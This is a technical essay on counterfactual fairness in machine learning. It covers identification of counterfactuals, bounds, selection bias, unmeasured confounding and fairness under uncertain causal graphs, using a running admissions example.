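The adjusted score is counterfactually fair under the first equation and unfair under the second, though it satisfies demographic parity under both. The raw score isn't fair under the second equation either. It gives this applicant 65 in both worlds only because U is 5, and an applicant with U = 0 would go from 60 to 70. A fair predictor under the second equation would be X for group 0 and 130 − X for group 1, which both equal 60 + U, but it would rank members of group 1 in reverse order of their scores.

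That sounds absurd if U is mostly knowledge of the subject. It is less absurd if U is outspokenness, and teachers reward outspoken pupils in group 0 but punish them in group 1. We can't tell from the scores which is true.

### One graph, many sets of equations

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations are compatible with the same observable distribution, and that experiments on every variable would not generally be enough to choose between them.

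De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, explains that when no hidden factor affects more than one variable, two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution must give the same result for every intervention, but they can give different counterfactuals. An experiment would reveal the distribution of scores if everyone were in group 0, and the distribution if everyone were in group 1. A counterfactual also requires matching each person's score in one distribution with their score in the other. Only one of the two scores can be observed for each person, so no experiment can reveal how they match. De Lara points out that this would remain true even if people agreed on a way to randomise race.

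A graph settles some questions about what would have happened. In one of De Lara's examples, the graph and data determine the average effect of a treatment among patients with given pre-treatment characteristics, but not among those who also had a particular outcome, because the treatment may have affected that outcome. Counterfactual fairness usually raises the second kind of question, because it conditions on the test score, which the group affects.

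### Making the choice explicit

De Lara objects that structural equations hide the choice of pairing and make it awkward to change. If the university replaced the 10 in its equation with 12, the model's average for group 1 would no longer match the records, but the pairing, which the data can't test, would stay the same because each applicant would still have the same rank in both groups.

De Lara's alternative, a canonical representation, separates the two parts. It gives each person one potential score for each group instead of a single noise value and an equation. If U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the university would proceed as follows.

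1. For each group, use the data to find the increasing function that turns a standard normal variable E into that group's scores. Here the functions are 60 + 10E and 70 + 10E.
2. Give each person two values, E₀ and E₁, one for each group. Each must have a standard normal distribution, but the university chooses how they are related, for example by setting their correlation, ρ.
3. Work out the person's E in their actual group, use the chosen relationship to infer the other E, and convert it into a score.

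The applicant who scored 65 has E₀ = 0.5.

| Chosen ρ | Applicant's score in group 1 | What the choice means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | Everyone keeps their rank |
| 0.5 | Average 72.5, standard deviation 8.7 | Rank partly carries over |
| 0 | Average 70, standard deviation 10 | The actual score is no guide to the other one |
| −1 | 65 | Ranks reverse |

Only the first step uses data, so the university can try a new pairing without refitting anything. De Lara proves that two structural causal models give the same counterfactuals exactly when they have the same canonical representation, so the method loses nothing relevant to fairness.

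Some pairings are impossible. With three groups, ranks can't reverse between every pair, because reversing them from group 0 to group 1 and again from group 1 to group 2 gives group 2 the same order as group 0.

De Lara criticizes research on counterfactual fairness for often adopting additive noise by default, without discussing what this implies. Additive noise commits the developer to ρ = 1, as in the first row of the table. De Lara accepts this as a legitimate choice but calls such choices arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because people can still argue about what the noise contains. If only part of U is luck that a change of group would redraw, a value of ρ between 0 and 1 is easier to defend than either extreme.

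### When there is only one answer

A developer can identify the counterfactual by assuming more about the equation. For a continuous score, it is enough that U is a single number, independent of the group, and that the score strictly increases with U in every group or strictly decreases with U in every group. Each person then keeps their rank, and the counterfactual score is

x′ = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x)),

where F₀(x) is the share of group 0 that scored x or less, and F₁⁻¹ converts that share back into a score in group 1. The university can estimate both functions from its records.

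This condition, called monotonicity, doesn't require the developer to recover the true U. Under X = 60 + 10A − U, the applicant has U = −5 instead of 5 but still gets 75 in group 1. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) makes the same point with three equations that fit the same data. In two of them, the effect of U has the same direction in both groups, and both give a counterfactual of 1.8. In the third, the direction changes between groups, and the counterfactual is 1.2.

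Monotonicity does not require additive noise either. If scores in group 1 were twice as spread out, with X = 70 + 2U, the applicant would score 80. Everyone would keep their rank, but X − 10A would no longer be fair.

A weaker condition, invertibility, requires only that the score and group together determine U. That isn't enough, because the reflected equation is invertible too.

Testing monotonicity directly would require finding out whether anyone ahead of another applicant in group 0 would fall behind that applicant in group 1. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare monotonicity to the assumption in epidemiology that there are no "defiers", people whose risk of a disease would fall if they were exposed to something that normally raises it. They accept that whether such an assumption is appropriate depends on the context. A difference in spread between the groups would rule out additive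 noise but would not show whether people keep their ranks.

### Several measurements at once

The condition for a single score doesn't carry over to records with several parts. Suppose the university treats an applicant's maths and reading marks as one two-part record. In group 0 the marks are 60 + U₁ and 60 + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are independent and have the same distribution. In group 1 they might be 70 + U₁ and 70 + U₂ or, with the noise terms swapped, 70 + U₂ and 70 + U₁. A group 0 applicant with 65 in maths and 58 in reading would get 75 and 68 in group 1 under the first version, and 68 and 75 under the second. Both versions fit the data, and in both each mark increases with its noise.

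De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues exclude the swap with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. They measure cost by squared distance. Under suitable conditions there is only one cheapest map T from the noise to the records of a group, and it is monotone in the sense that

(T(u) − T(v)) · (u − v) ≥ 0

for any two noise values u and v, where the dot multiplies matching parts and adds the results. To compute a counterfactual, they run the map for the person's actual group backwards to recover the noise, then run the map for the other group forwards.

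Their theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the noise has as many dimensions as the record, that the distributions are smooth and well behaved, and that the real mechanism is an optimal transport map. The swapped equation fits the records equally well, but the theorem rules it out by assumption because it is not an optimal transport map. The way schools actually produce marks need not be an optimal transport map either.

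The researcher must also choose a distribution for the noise. With a single score, the choice doesn't matter because it leaves ranks unchanged. With several measurements, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice makes counterfactuals indeterminate. They fix the distribution as uniform over a cube, which they argue loses no generality. But following one optimal transport map backwards and then another forwards doesn't always produce an optimal transport map, so a different noise distribution can lead to a different counterfactual.

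The main test used simulated ellipses with known counterfactuals. Each ellipse had two hidden sizes, and the task was to predict from one point on it where that point would be at other angles. The average error was 0.76 per cent with optimal transport, 2.30 per cent for a similar network without it, and 607 per cent for an earlier method. This is good evidence that the method can learn the right map when its assumptions hold. In the simulation, however, changing the angle only multiplied each hidden size by a positive factor, so no ranks could reverse.

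They had no correct counterfactuals for a second test, on chest X-rays, so they checked properties that any causal model must have. One is reversibility, meaning that changing a characteristic and then changing it back should restore the original image. They warn that passing such checks doesn't show that the counterfactuals are identified. For example, the reflected equation passes the reversibility check, since an applicant in group 0 who scored 62 would score 68 in group 1, and changing the group back returns the score to 62.

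*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) also warns against evaluating predictors with counterfactuals generated from a model that the data can't identify. It instead uses measures of individual fairness, which check whether similar people receive similar predictions. These measures avoid invented records, but they don't measure counterfactual fairness. If "similar" means having similar test scores, the raw score does well on them under either equation.

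### Fairness across several candidate models

A developer who can't choose between models can try to satisfy all of them, but this can leave very little information to predict from. Under the original equations, exact fairness requires equal predictions for a member of group 0 and a member of group 1 who are each five points above their own group's average. Under the reflected equations, that same member of group 0 must get the same prediction as a member of group 1 who is five points below average. A predictor that satisfies both requirements can use how far an applicant is from the group average, but not whether the applicant is above or below it.

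Russell, Kusner and colleagues proposed a looser requirement in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). Let xₐ be a person's actual record and xₐ′ the record that a candidate model gives them in group a′. A predictor f is approximately counterfactually fair in that model if, for every person and every alternative group,

|f(xₐ, a) − f(xₐ′, a′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference the developer will tolerate. If the model gives a distribution of counterfactual records instead of a single one, the inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, given the person's actual record and group. Tian and colleagues use the strict version, which allows no exceptions. To cover several models, the developer trains the predictor to be accurate and penalises it for breaking the inequality in any of them.

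Suppose an applicant's later success equals the number of points by which they beat their group's average, and the groups are the same size. If the university trusts the original equation, it can predict success perfectly with X − 60 − 10A. If it wants fairness under both equations with a tolerance of four points, the most accurate predictor under squared error stays between −2 and 2, so everyone more than two points above their group's average gets the same prediction of 2. If the tolerance is zero, the prediction is zero for every applicant.

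The loss of accuracy depends on which models are on the list. Two models that disagree only about the size of an advantage would reduce accuracy much less than two that disagree about its direction. A shorter list reduces the loss further, but the guarantee doesn't extend to models the developer left out. De Lara suggests that canonical representations could help, since they make it easy to produce candidate models that differ only in their pairings.

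*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) also combines several models, but aims for predictions that satisfy the original criterion instead of the relaxed one.

### Bounds on a known graph

Another response is to calculate the range of answers that the graph and data allow. Wu, Zhang and Wu proposed such upper and lower bounds for counterfactual fairness in 2019 and used them to build classifiers.

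Suppose, as before, that the university sees only whether an applicant reached the pass mark of 65, which a quarter of group 0 and three quarters of group 1 do. There are four types of applicant: those who would pass in either group, only in group 1, only in group 0, or in neither. The first two types together make up 75 per cent of people, and the first and third together make up 25 per cent, so the share who would pass in either group can be anything from 0 to 25 per cent. For an applicant in group 1 who passed, the chance of having passed in group 0 is therefore bounded between 0 and 0.25/0.75, or one third. The original equation gives one third and the reflected equation gives zero.

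*PC-Fairness* (2019) applies the same idea to larger graphs. It describes each type by a response function, which gives a variable's value for every setting of its direct causes. It then searches for the mixes of types that give the largest and smallest unfairness consistent with the data. These two values are the bounds, and they are equal when the graph and data identify the answer. The method also covers path-specific effects.

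*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) uses a cruder calculation for systems that learn by trying options and observing the rewards. It replaces the unknown counterfactual values of the sensitive attribute's descendants with the least and most favourable ones. For the applicant who passed, this gives a range from 0 to 1, because the calculation ignores how rarely members of group 0 reach 65.

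Bounds can be enough to show that a decision rule is unfair. If the university admits everyone who reaches 65, an applicant admitted from group 1 would have had at most a one in three chance of admission in group 0, so the rule is unfair whichever equation is correct. But if the university raises the pass mark for group 1 to 75, so that it admits a quarter of each group, the chance that someone admitted from group 1 would also have been admitted in group 0 could be anything from 0 to 1. The original equation implies that this rule is perfectly fair, while the reflected equation implies that everyone admitted would have been rejected in the other group.

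To make searching over every possible kind of noise feasible, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) limits the number of hidden states the search must consider. The paper explains that this limit adds no assumption, because a model within the limit can still reproduce both the observed data and the true value of the fairness measure. The bounds are uncertain when the sample is finite, so the paper reports 95 per cent intervals. It says the bounds should widen as the user assumes less, for example when the graph is only partly known.

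### What the graph can guarantee by itself

The model with ρ = 0 fits the university's graph and data, and in it an applicant's actual score gives no information about the score they would have had in the other group. A predictor is fair in that model only if an applicant's prediction equals the prediction for every score they might have had in the other group, so the prediction must be the same for everyone. If the university wants a guarantee of fairness in every model that fits, and the test score is its only information apart from the group, it can't use the score at all, even though its graph is correct.

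The same argument applies when the records also contain variables that the group doesn't affect. If there are no hidden common causes, the predictor can use those variables freely, but its output can't vary with anything else. Following Kusner and colleagues' rule about non-descendants is therefore the only way to guarantee counterfactual fairness when the developer has only a graph and data.

A graph is thus enough for a predictor that uses only non-descendants of A, but counterfactual fairness requires more than a graph if the predictor uses descendants. For instance, the university could use an applicant's month of birth without assuming anything about U. To use the test score, it would have to defend a claim about how each applicant would have scored in the other group, such as the claim that everyone would have kept their rank.

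## Hidden common causes and selected samples

Knowing that everyone would have kept their rank is enough to calculate counterfactual scores only if applicants' group membership is unrelated to their background noise. A hidden factor that affects both group and score can make membership and noise related, and so can the process that selects who appears in the data.

### Why the usual graphs imply ignorability

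X(0) and X(1) are the scores a person would get in groups 0 and 1. Ignorability means that A is independent of the pair (X(0), X(1)).

Most graphs in the fairness literature imply ignorability, because no arrow points into A and the designers assume independent noise terms. In the running example, the two scores are 60 + U and 70 + U. Since U is independent of A, both scores are too. Jake Fawkes, Robin Evans and Dino Sejdinovic objected in 2022 that ignorability is a very strong assumption, the kind researchers normally make only about randomised trials.

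A hidden common cause makes the assumption false. In the earlier example, more members of group 1 were born in cities, which raised the gap between the groups from 10 points to 12. A university with no record of birthplace would attribute all 12 points to group membership and use the adjusted score X − 12A. The applicant who scored 65 would then get an adjusted score of 65 in the actual world and 75 − 12 = 63 in the counterfactual one.

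### When the data contain only people who got in

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic's main argument is about selection. Fairness datasets typically contain people who applied for a loan, whom the police arrested or whom a college admitted. If S = 1 marks the people in the data, a model of the usual kind fitted to them requires ignorability under selection:

A is independent of (X(0), X(1)) given S = 1.

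This can fail even when ignorability holds in the whole population. Suppose the groups are equal in size, U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the university keeps records only of applicants it admitted, all of whom scored at least 65. Admission required a U of at least 5 in group 0 but only −5 in group 1.

| | All applicants | Admitted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in group 0 | 60 | 71.4 |
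| Average score in group 1 | 70 | 75.1 |
| Gap between the groups | 10 | 3.7 |
| Average that members of group 0 would have scored in group 1 | 70 | 81.4 |

In any model where the noise is independent of A, the scores that admitted members of group 0 would have had in group 1 must have the same distribution as the actual scores of admitted members of group 1. The average of these counterfactual scores must therefore be 75.1 in the model, but the true average is 81.4. Changing the equation for X can't fix this error, because it comes from the independence assumption.

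Matching ranks doesn't work either. The group 0 applicant who scored 65 now ranks lowest among that group's admitted members, so matching ranks pairs this applicant with the lowest-ranked admitted member of group 1, who also scored 65. The correct counterfactual is still 75.

If ignorability holds in the population, selection preserves the independence of A and U exactly when the chance of entering the data splits into two factors, one for the group and one for the background:

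P(S = 1 | A = a, U = u) = g(a) h(u).

This would be true if the university admitted everyone with a U of at least 5, by setting the pass mark at 65 for group 0 and 75 for group 1. It would also be true if members of group 1 were twice as likely as members of group 0 to apply, whatever their U. It isn't true with a single pass mark, because the U that an applicant needs then depends on the group.

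In the thesis *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, which reprints the 2022 paper, Fawkes (2025) concludes that selection bias is almost always present when people apply fair machine learning. Because of this bias, most causal effects can't be identified from observational data alone.

### Selection in the law school data

The law school survey illustrates the problem. Its students had all finished college, taken the entrance exam, applied and been admitted. Kusner and colleagues' model treats a student's knowledge K as independent of race. But law schools admit people partly on grades and exam scores. If being of a particular race lowers people's marks at a given K, applicants of that race need more knowledge to get in, so race and K are related among admitted students even if they are unrelated in the population.

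A model that forces K to be independent of race among the students will then underestimate the effect of race, as the 3.7-point gap in the table does. Lower admission thresholds for the disadvantaged group could reduce or reverse this error.

An analyst can find evidence of selection by comparing each group's share of the sample with its share of the population. In the running example, group 1 makes up half of the applicants but 69 per cent of those admitted. This difference shows that group membership is related to selection. If applicants' abilities also affected admission, ignorability among the admitted is hard to defend.

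Correcting for selection usually requires information about the people missing from the sample. According to *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025), even a randomised trial within a selected subgroup can't fully eliminate the bias. The paper proposes a way to recover population effects from such trials, but the method is little help with race, which no one can assign at random. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Berkeley records they analyse may also come from a selected group, but they don't address the problem.

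### An applicant with a disability

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic give the example of a law school applicant whose disability halves the time they can study each day. Someone who does well enough to apply despite this is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. Yet the usual counterfactual turns them into an average applicant without the disability.

The table shows how this happens if group 0 consists of people with the disability. An average admitted member of group 0 scored 71.4 and would have scored 81.4 without the disability. A model fitted to the admitted applicants estimates the score without the disability as 75.1, which is the average for group 1.

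Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He assumes that nobody would score higher with the disability than without it, and considers a predictor that adds a person's potential scores with and without the disability, using positive weights. Suppose the predictor is the average of the two, and two applicants both scored 75. The applicant with the disability would have scored 85 without it, and so gets (75 + 85)/2 = 80. The other would have scored 65 with the disability, and so gets (65 + 75)/2 = 70. Under Silva's assumption, an applicant with the disability never gets a lower prediction than someone without it who has the same score.

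This argument supports the direction of the correction but not its size. If the university estimates the gap from admitted applicants, the two predictions are 76.8 and 73.2, so the difference is 3.7 points instead of 10. Silva also compares two people with the same score, whereas the original complaint compares an average applicant from each group. Those two average applicants both get a prediction of 73.3 with the 3.7-point gap, but with the correct equation the applicant with the disability gets 76.4 and the other gets 70.1. The complaint is justified when the model comes from a selected sample, but it isn't an objection to the definition of counterfactual fairness.

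Silva sees more merit in a different criticism. The disability will still make it harder to graduate, so a favourable prediction may lead a student into a course they are likely to fail. Silva responds that institutions should share the burden of failure, for example by making it easy to transfer to a more suitable course.

### Must the causes of a sensitive attribute be protected too?

The two sides also disagree about which attributes count as sensitive. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic say that counterfactual fairness explicitly requires the set of sensitive attributes to include the causes of its members. If a person's religion is sensitive and their parents' religion affects it, then the parents' religion must be sensitive. The rule matters for ignorability because, if it holds, nothing outside the set can affect both the set and the test score.

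The original paper by Kusner and colleagues is ambiguous on this point. They allow a predictor to use an unprotected cause of A, but add that one should typically expect the sensitive attributes to include their causes. Silva says the passage followed a discussion with reviewers and takes responsibility for its confusing wording, but insists that the definition never required including those causes. On this view, people decide which attributes to protect before they apply the definition.

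Silva is right about the definition, but dropping the rule makes the causal modelling harder. If the parents' religion is unprotected and also affects which school a child attends, it is a common cause of A and the test score, and the university has to measure it. Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important and thinks the 2022 paper doesn't go far enough, because the selection process often changes between training a predictor and using it.

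### How much unfairness could a hidden factor cause?

Researchers usually can't tell from the data how strong a hidden factor is. In a sensitivity analysis, they instead assume a strength, calculate the consequences, and leave experts to judge whether that strength is plausible. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) developed such an analysis for equations with additive noise. In its law school example, race affects college grades and the exam score, and grades also affect the exam score. A hidden factor may affect both grades and the exam score, which would make their noise terms correlated.

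1. Fit a model that assumes the noise terms are independent, and train a predictor on its residuals.
2. Choose a correlation p between the noise terms, refit the equations with that correlation, and treat the result as the truth.
3. Use the refitted equations to calculate each student's marks had their race been different.
4. Put those marks through the original predictor, and average the squared changes in its predictions.

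Unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspected that a slightly misspecified model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second.

There is also an algebraic reason to doubt that the hidden factor caused much of this unfairness. Let the grades be G = aA + E₁ and the exam score L = cA + bG + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are correlated noise terms, and let r be the slope of a regression of E₂ on E₁. A regression of L on A and G that ignores the correlation gives A a coefficient of c − ra and G a coefficient of b + r. Both coefficients are wrong, but the residual is E₂ − rE₁, which doesn't contain A, so a predictor based on the residuals is still counterfactually fair.

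The same cancellation occurs with the paper's curved equations, which have normally distributed noise, if the fit doesn't penalize large coefficients. Kilbertus and colleagues did penalize them, which may account for some of the unfairness they measured. A hidden factor that affects A itself, like birthplace in the example above, would not cancel in this way.

Their second dataset came from a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. The task was to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the sensitive attribute. With three noise terms, some combinations of correlations are mathematically impossible, so making every permitted correlation as large as possible doesn't always give the worst case. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore used an optimisation program to search for the worst combination. Unfairness again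 rose, levelled off and then rose slightly.

In both datasets, the counterfactually fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than ordinary predictors, whether or not those used race as an input, at every strength of confounding tested. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured unfairness differently for the two kinds of predictor. They scored the fair predictor by how much its predictions changed with race, and the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's.

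### Hidden factors that affect the group

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden factors to link the sensitive attribute with the outcome, the mediators or the observed confounders. They bound average direct, indirect and spurious effects rather than testing counterfactual fairness, and don't assume additive noise.

A parameter Γ limits the strength of the hidden factor, and Γ = 1 means there is no hidden factor. If half the people with the same observed confounders belong to a group, Γ = 2 allows a hidden trait to be between two thirds and four thirds as common in that group as among all those people. For a chosen Γ, the method calculates the largest and smallest effects consistent with the data. It then trains a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst-case effect below a limit set by the user.

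Schröder and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a hidden factor, where an effect of zero is fair.

| Training method | Bounds on direct effect | Bounds on indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fairness constraint that ignores hidden factors | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fairness constraint that allows for hidden factors | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

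Adding any fairness constraint produced most of the improvement in the indirect effect. Allowing for hidden factors improved the direct effect further, but the size of this advantage is uncertain because the bounds for the simpler constraint varied by about 0.05 across five training runs.

They also predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders from a survey of US prison inmates. The unconstrained network tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the robust one predicted similar lengths for both groups. They had no true effects to check these results against. The survey leaves out offenders who avoided prison, and the method's bounds account for hidden common causes but not for this kind of selection.

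### Allowing for people missing from the data

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, include selection in their sensitivity analysis. They judged that 85 per cent of the benchmark datasets they reviewed, including the law school data, had selection bias. Their software takes two inputs: a causal graph that includes a variable for entry into the data, and a limit on the share of people missing. It then searches for the best and worst values of a fairness measure.

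Even a few missing people can affect a fairness assessment. In one analysis of an income predictor, the upper bound on the difference in error rates between groups reached its maximum possible value when 5 per cent of people could be missing and 5 per cent of recorded outcomes could be wrong. Across datasets, demographic parity was more robust than measures that depend on recorded outcomes.

They found that under selection alone, the bound on counterfactual unfairness grew only in proportion to the share of people missing from the dataset. If a predictor is counterfactually fair to everyone in a dataset that covers 95 per cent of the population, it can be unfair to at most 5 per cent of people. But this calculation assumes the analyst already knows how unfair the predictor is to the people in the dataset, and selection is one reason this is hard to know.

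### Do methods without a graph avoid these problems?

A flip test largely avoids the problem of hidden common causes, because the auditor changes the record directly and doesn't need to infer how group membership affected anyone's life. The share of decisions that change still depends on which records the auditor tests.

Selection also affects methods that match the distributions of groups. If the university equalises the average scores of the applicants it admitted, it deducts 3.7 points from each group 1 score. Applying that adjustment to all applicants gives group averages of 60 and 66.3, so the predictions violate both demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. Similarly, even if group can't be predicted from a learned representation among admitted applicants, it may be predictable among all applicants. These methods can still match distributions when there are hidden common causes,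 but such causes undermine any claim that the matched predictions are counterfactually fair.

Selection can also happen before anyone applies. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm with such a reputation for discrimination that women know not to apply. Comparing the people it hires with its applicants could make the firm look fair, and no adjustment to the applicants' data would restore the missing women to the sample.

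A causal graph can include a variable for admission or a hidden cause of A, which an analyst can use as the starting point for a sensitivity analysis. The graph doesn't help with this if its designer omits those variables, as the usual law school graph omits admission. But a critic can at least see the omission in a published graph, whereas a method that only matches distributions includes no causal account of how people entered the data.

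## Working from a partly known graph

A developer who doesn't know the causal graph can try to learn it from data with a causal discovery algorithm, which looks for patterns of independence between variables. These algorithms rarely recover every arrow, so the developer needs fairness guarantees that hold even when some arrows are unknown.

### What data can reveal about a graph

Suppose a bank has records of disability, income and savings, and disability is the sensitive attribute. Disabled people have lower savings on average, but among people with the same income, disability and savings are unrelated. Three graphs fit this pattern:

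- disability → income → savings
- disability ← income ← savings
- disability ← income → savings

More data can't distinguish the three graphs, because they all imply the same independence. An algorithm therefore reports a single graph with two undirected edges, disability — income — savings, which represents all three.

A fourth graph, disability → income ← savings, implies a different pattern, in which disability and savings are unrelated overall but related among people with the same income. An algorithm can recognise this arrangement, called a collider, and direct both arrows.

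Background knowledge can determine the direction of more edges. If everyone's disability dates from birth, neither income nor savings can have caused it, so only the first of the three graphs remains possible.

The PC algorithm tests whether pairs of variables remain related when others are held fixed. GES scores graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for extra arrows. FCI resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) ran all three on 100,000 simulated records of six variables with normally distributed noise. Each algorithm correctly directed four of the seven arrows and left the other three undirected. More data could not have settled the directions of those three.

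Algorithms that make stronger assumptions can direct the remaining edges. LiNGAM, a fourth algorithm, assumes linear equations and noise that is not normally distributed. It returned a fully directed but incorrect graph for the same simulation. It recovered the true graph only when the researchers switched to uniform noise.

### Sorting the features

A predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. Zuo and colleagues (2022) apply this rule to a class of graphs by sorting the variables into three types. Definite descendants are downstream of A in every graph in the class, definite non-descendants in none, and possible descendants in only some.

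In the bank's class of three graphs, both income and savings are possible descendants of disability. In the collider graph, income is a definite descendant and savings is a definite non-descendant, so the bank could safely use savings.

A class can contain too many graphs to check one by one, so Zuo and colleagues give a shortcut and prove that it works. To classify a variable T, the developer finds the neighbours of A that lie on possible routes from A to T, considering only routes where no edge joins two non-consecutive variables.

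1. If there are no such neighbours, T is a definite non-descendant.
2. If A has a definite arrow into one of them, T is a definite descendant.
3. If two of them have no edge between them, T is also a definite descendant. They can't both be causes of A, because that would form a collider, which the algorithm would have detected. A must therefore affect at least one of them, and T through it.
4. Otherwise, T is a possible descendant.

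A strict predictor, called Fair, uses only the definite non-descendants. FairRelax adds the possible descendants, which gives up the guarantee in return for accuracy.

### When nothing in the records causes A

Zuo and colleagues also consider a sensitive attribute A with no causes in the graph, such as sex in a file of school records. Every edge at A must then point away from it. If A → B and B — C, with no edge between A and C, the edge between B and C must point to C, because the reverse would create a collider at B. Repeating this argument along each route leaves no variable that is only a possible descendant of A. Some arrows elsewhere may remain unknown, but the developer selects the same features as someone who knows the whole graph.

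If the protected attribute A has no causes and shares no hidden causes with other variables, the developer doesn't need a discovery algorithm. A's non-descendants are independent of it and, under faithfulness, its descendants are not, so the safe features are the ones statistically unrelated to A. Almost all the causal knowledge this requires is the assumption that nothing causes A.

Zuo and colleagues tested their predictors on simulated data from 100 random graphs of each size. They first derived the class from the true graph, then repeated the test with a class that GES learned from the data. These are the results for graphs with ten variables. Unfairness is the average difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions.

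| Predictor | Unfairness, true class | Error, true class | Unfairness, learned class | Error, learned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.264 | 0.616 |
| All features except A | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.203 | 0.631 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.084 | 1.071 |
| Fair | 0.000 | 1.137 | 0.079 | 1.112 |
| Non-descendants in the true graph | 0.000 | 1.065 | 0.000 | 1.079 |

Zuo and colleagues see little difference in FairRelax's performance between the two tests, although its unfairness more than tripled. Fair lost its guarantee and was hardly fairer than FairRelax, because GES had misclassified some descendants as safe.

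Another experiment predicted the mathematics grades of 395 students. GES, together with the assumption that nothing causes sex, identified four descendants of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Removing sex and these four features reduced unfairness from 0.761 to zero and raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51. However, the measured unfairness had to be zero, because the counterfactuals came from a graph in the same class that GES had learned. With only 395 records, GES could also have missed weak effects of sex on the remaining features.

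### Using possible descendants within limits

Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, use every feature and limit the unfairness that could result. They ask the counterfactual question about a context, which is a set of feature values that describes a subgroup or, if it includes every feature, an individual. If the context contains no definite or possible descendants of A, they treat the counterfactual as identified. Otherwise they calculate bounds, as they would for applicants who scored 65, because the score is a descendant of A.

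The condition for identification is too weak as stated. Suppose the university has learned only the undirected edge A — X, and asks how group 0 as a whole would have scored in group 1. The context is empty, so the condition holds. But the average would have been 70 if A affects X and would have stayed at 60 if X affects A, so the university also needs to know the direction of the edge. Even if it does, the published formula changes A and leaves the other features as recorded, so it gives 60 when A affects X and the correct answer is 70.

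Su and colleagues calculate the bounds by taking each set of features in the context that might be descendants of A and searching for the values that would make the prediction most and least favourable. This requires knowing which features might be descendants, but not the rest of the graph. A feature that A doesn't affect becomes independent of A once A's direct causes are held fixed. The algorithm therefore learns only the edges around A, then tests whether every other feature depends on A while holding fixed each set of neighbours that could be A's direct causes. If a feature remains dependent on A for every set, it is a definite descendant.

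The developer then trains an ordinary classifier and calculates probabilities for overturning its decisions, so some of the final decisions are random. The overturning probabilities are chosen to minimize errors while keeping the worst-case difference between actual and counterfactual probabilities within a set limit, which was five percentage points in the experiments.

In a simulation with four contexts, all four pairs of bounds contained the true effect. Three of them also contained zero, so they couldn't show whether the predictor was unfair. In one of those three contexts, the true effect was 0.146 and the bounds were −0.102 and 0.197.

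The method still compared well with the alternatives on simulated data with 20 variables, the census income data and the Florida court records, which are known as COMPAS after a risk-scoring tool used in the courts.

| Predictor | Simulation: accuracy | Unfairness | Census: accuracy | Unfairness | COMPAS: accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 85.7% | 0.211 | 78.7% | 0.193 | 68.3% | 0.232 |
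| Fair | 79.5% | 0.057 | 70.4% | 0.097 | 63.1% | 0.188 |
| Su and colleagues | 83.5% | 0.044 | 75.3% | 0.043 | 65.2% | 0.048 |

The simulation is the better evidence, because Su and colleagues knew the true model. But its contexts contained only two features, so it tested fairness to subgroups rather than individuals. For the real datasets, they drew a graph at random from the class of graphs that the PC algorithm had learned and treated it as the truth. Their accuracy on the census data is also close to that of a dummy classifier, which Chiappa and Gillam reported as roughly 74 per cent.

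### Auditing a model with many graphs

An auditor's estimate of how unfair an existing model is can depend on the graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) repeat the audit with many graphs.

1. Resample the data many times and run a discovery algorithm on each sample, with restrictions such as "nothing causes race".
2. List every graph in each resulting class.
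3. Fit linear equations to each graph and compute everyone's counterfactual record.
4. Count the predictions that change, and report the average and a 95 per cent interval across the graphs.

They also measure how much the graphs disagree. If a proportion p of the graphs contain a particular arrow, its uncertainty is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the graphs all agree and 1 when they are evenly split. The overall score is the average across all arrows that appear in any graph.

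In a simulation with A and two other features, this score was 0.77 with no domain knowledge. It fell to 0.37 after specifying that A comes before the other features, and to 0.15 with further restrictions. With no domain knowledge, an estimated 20.5 per cent of a logistic regression model's unfavourable predictions would become favourable if A changed from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 60 per cent. With the most domain knowledge, the estimate was 57.6 per cent, with an interval from 50 to 63 per cent.

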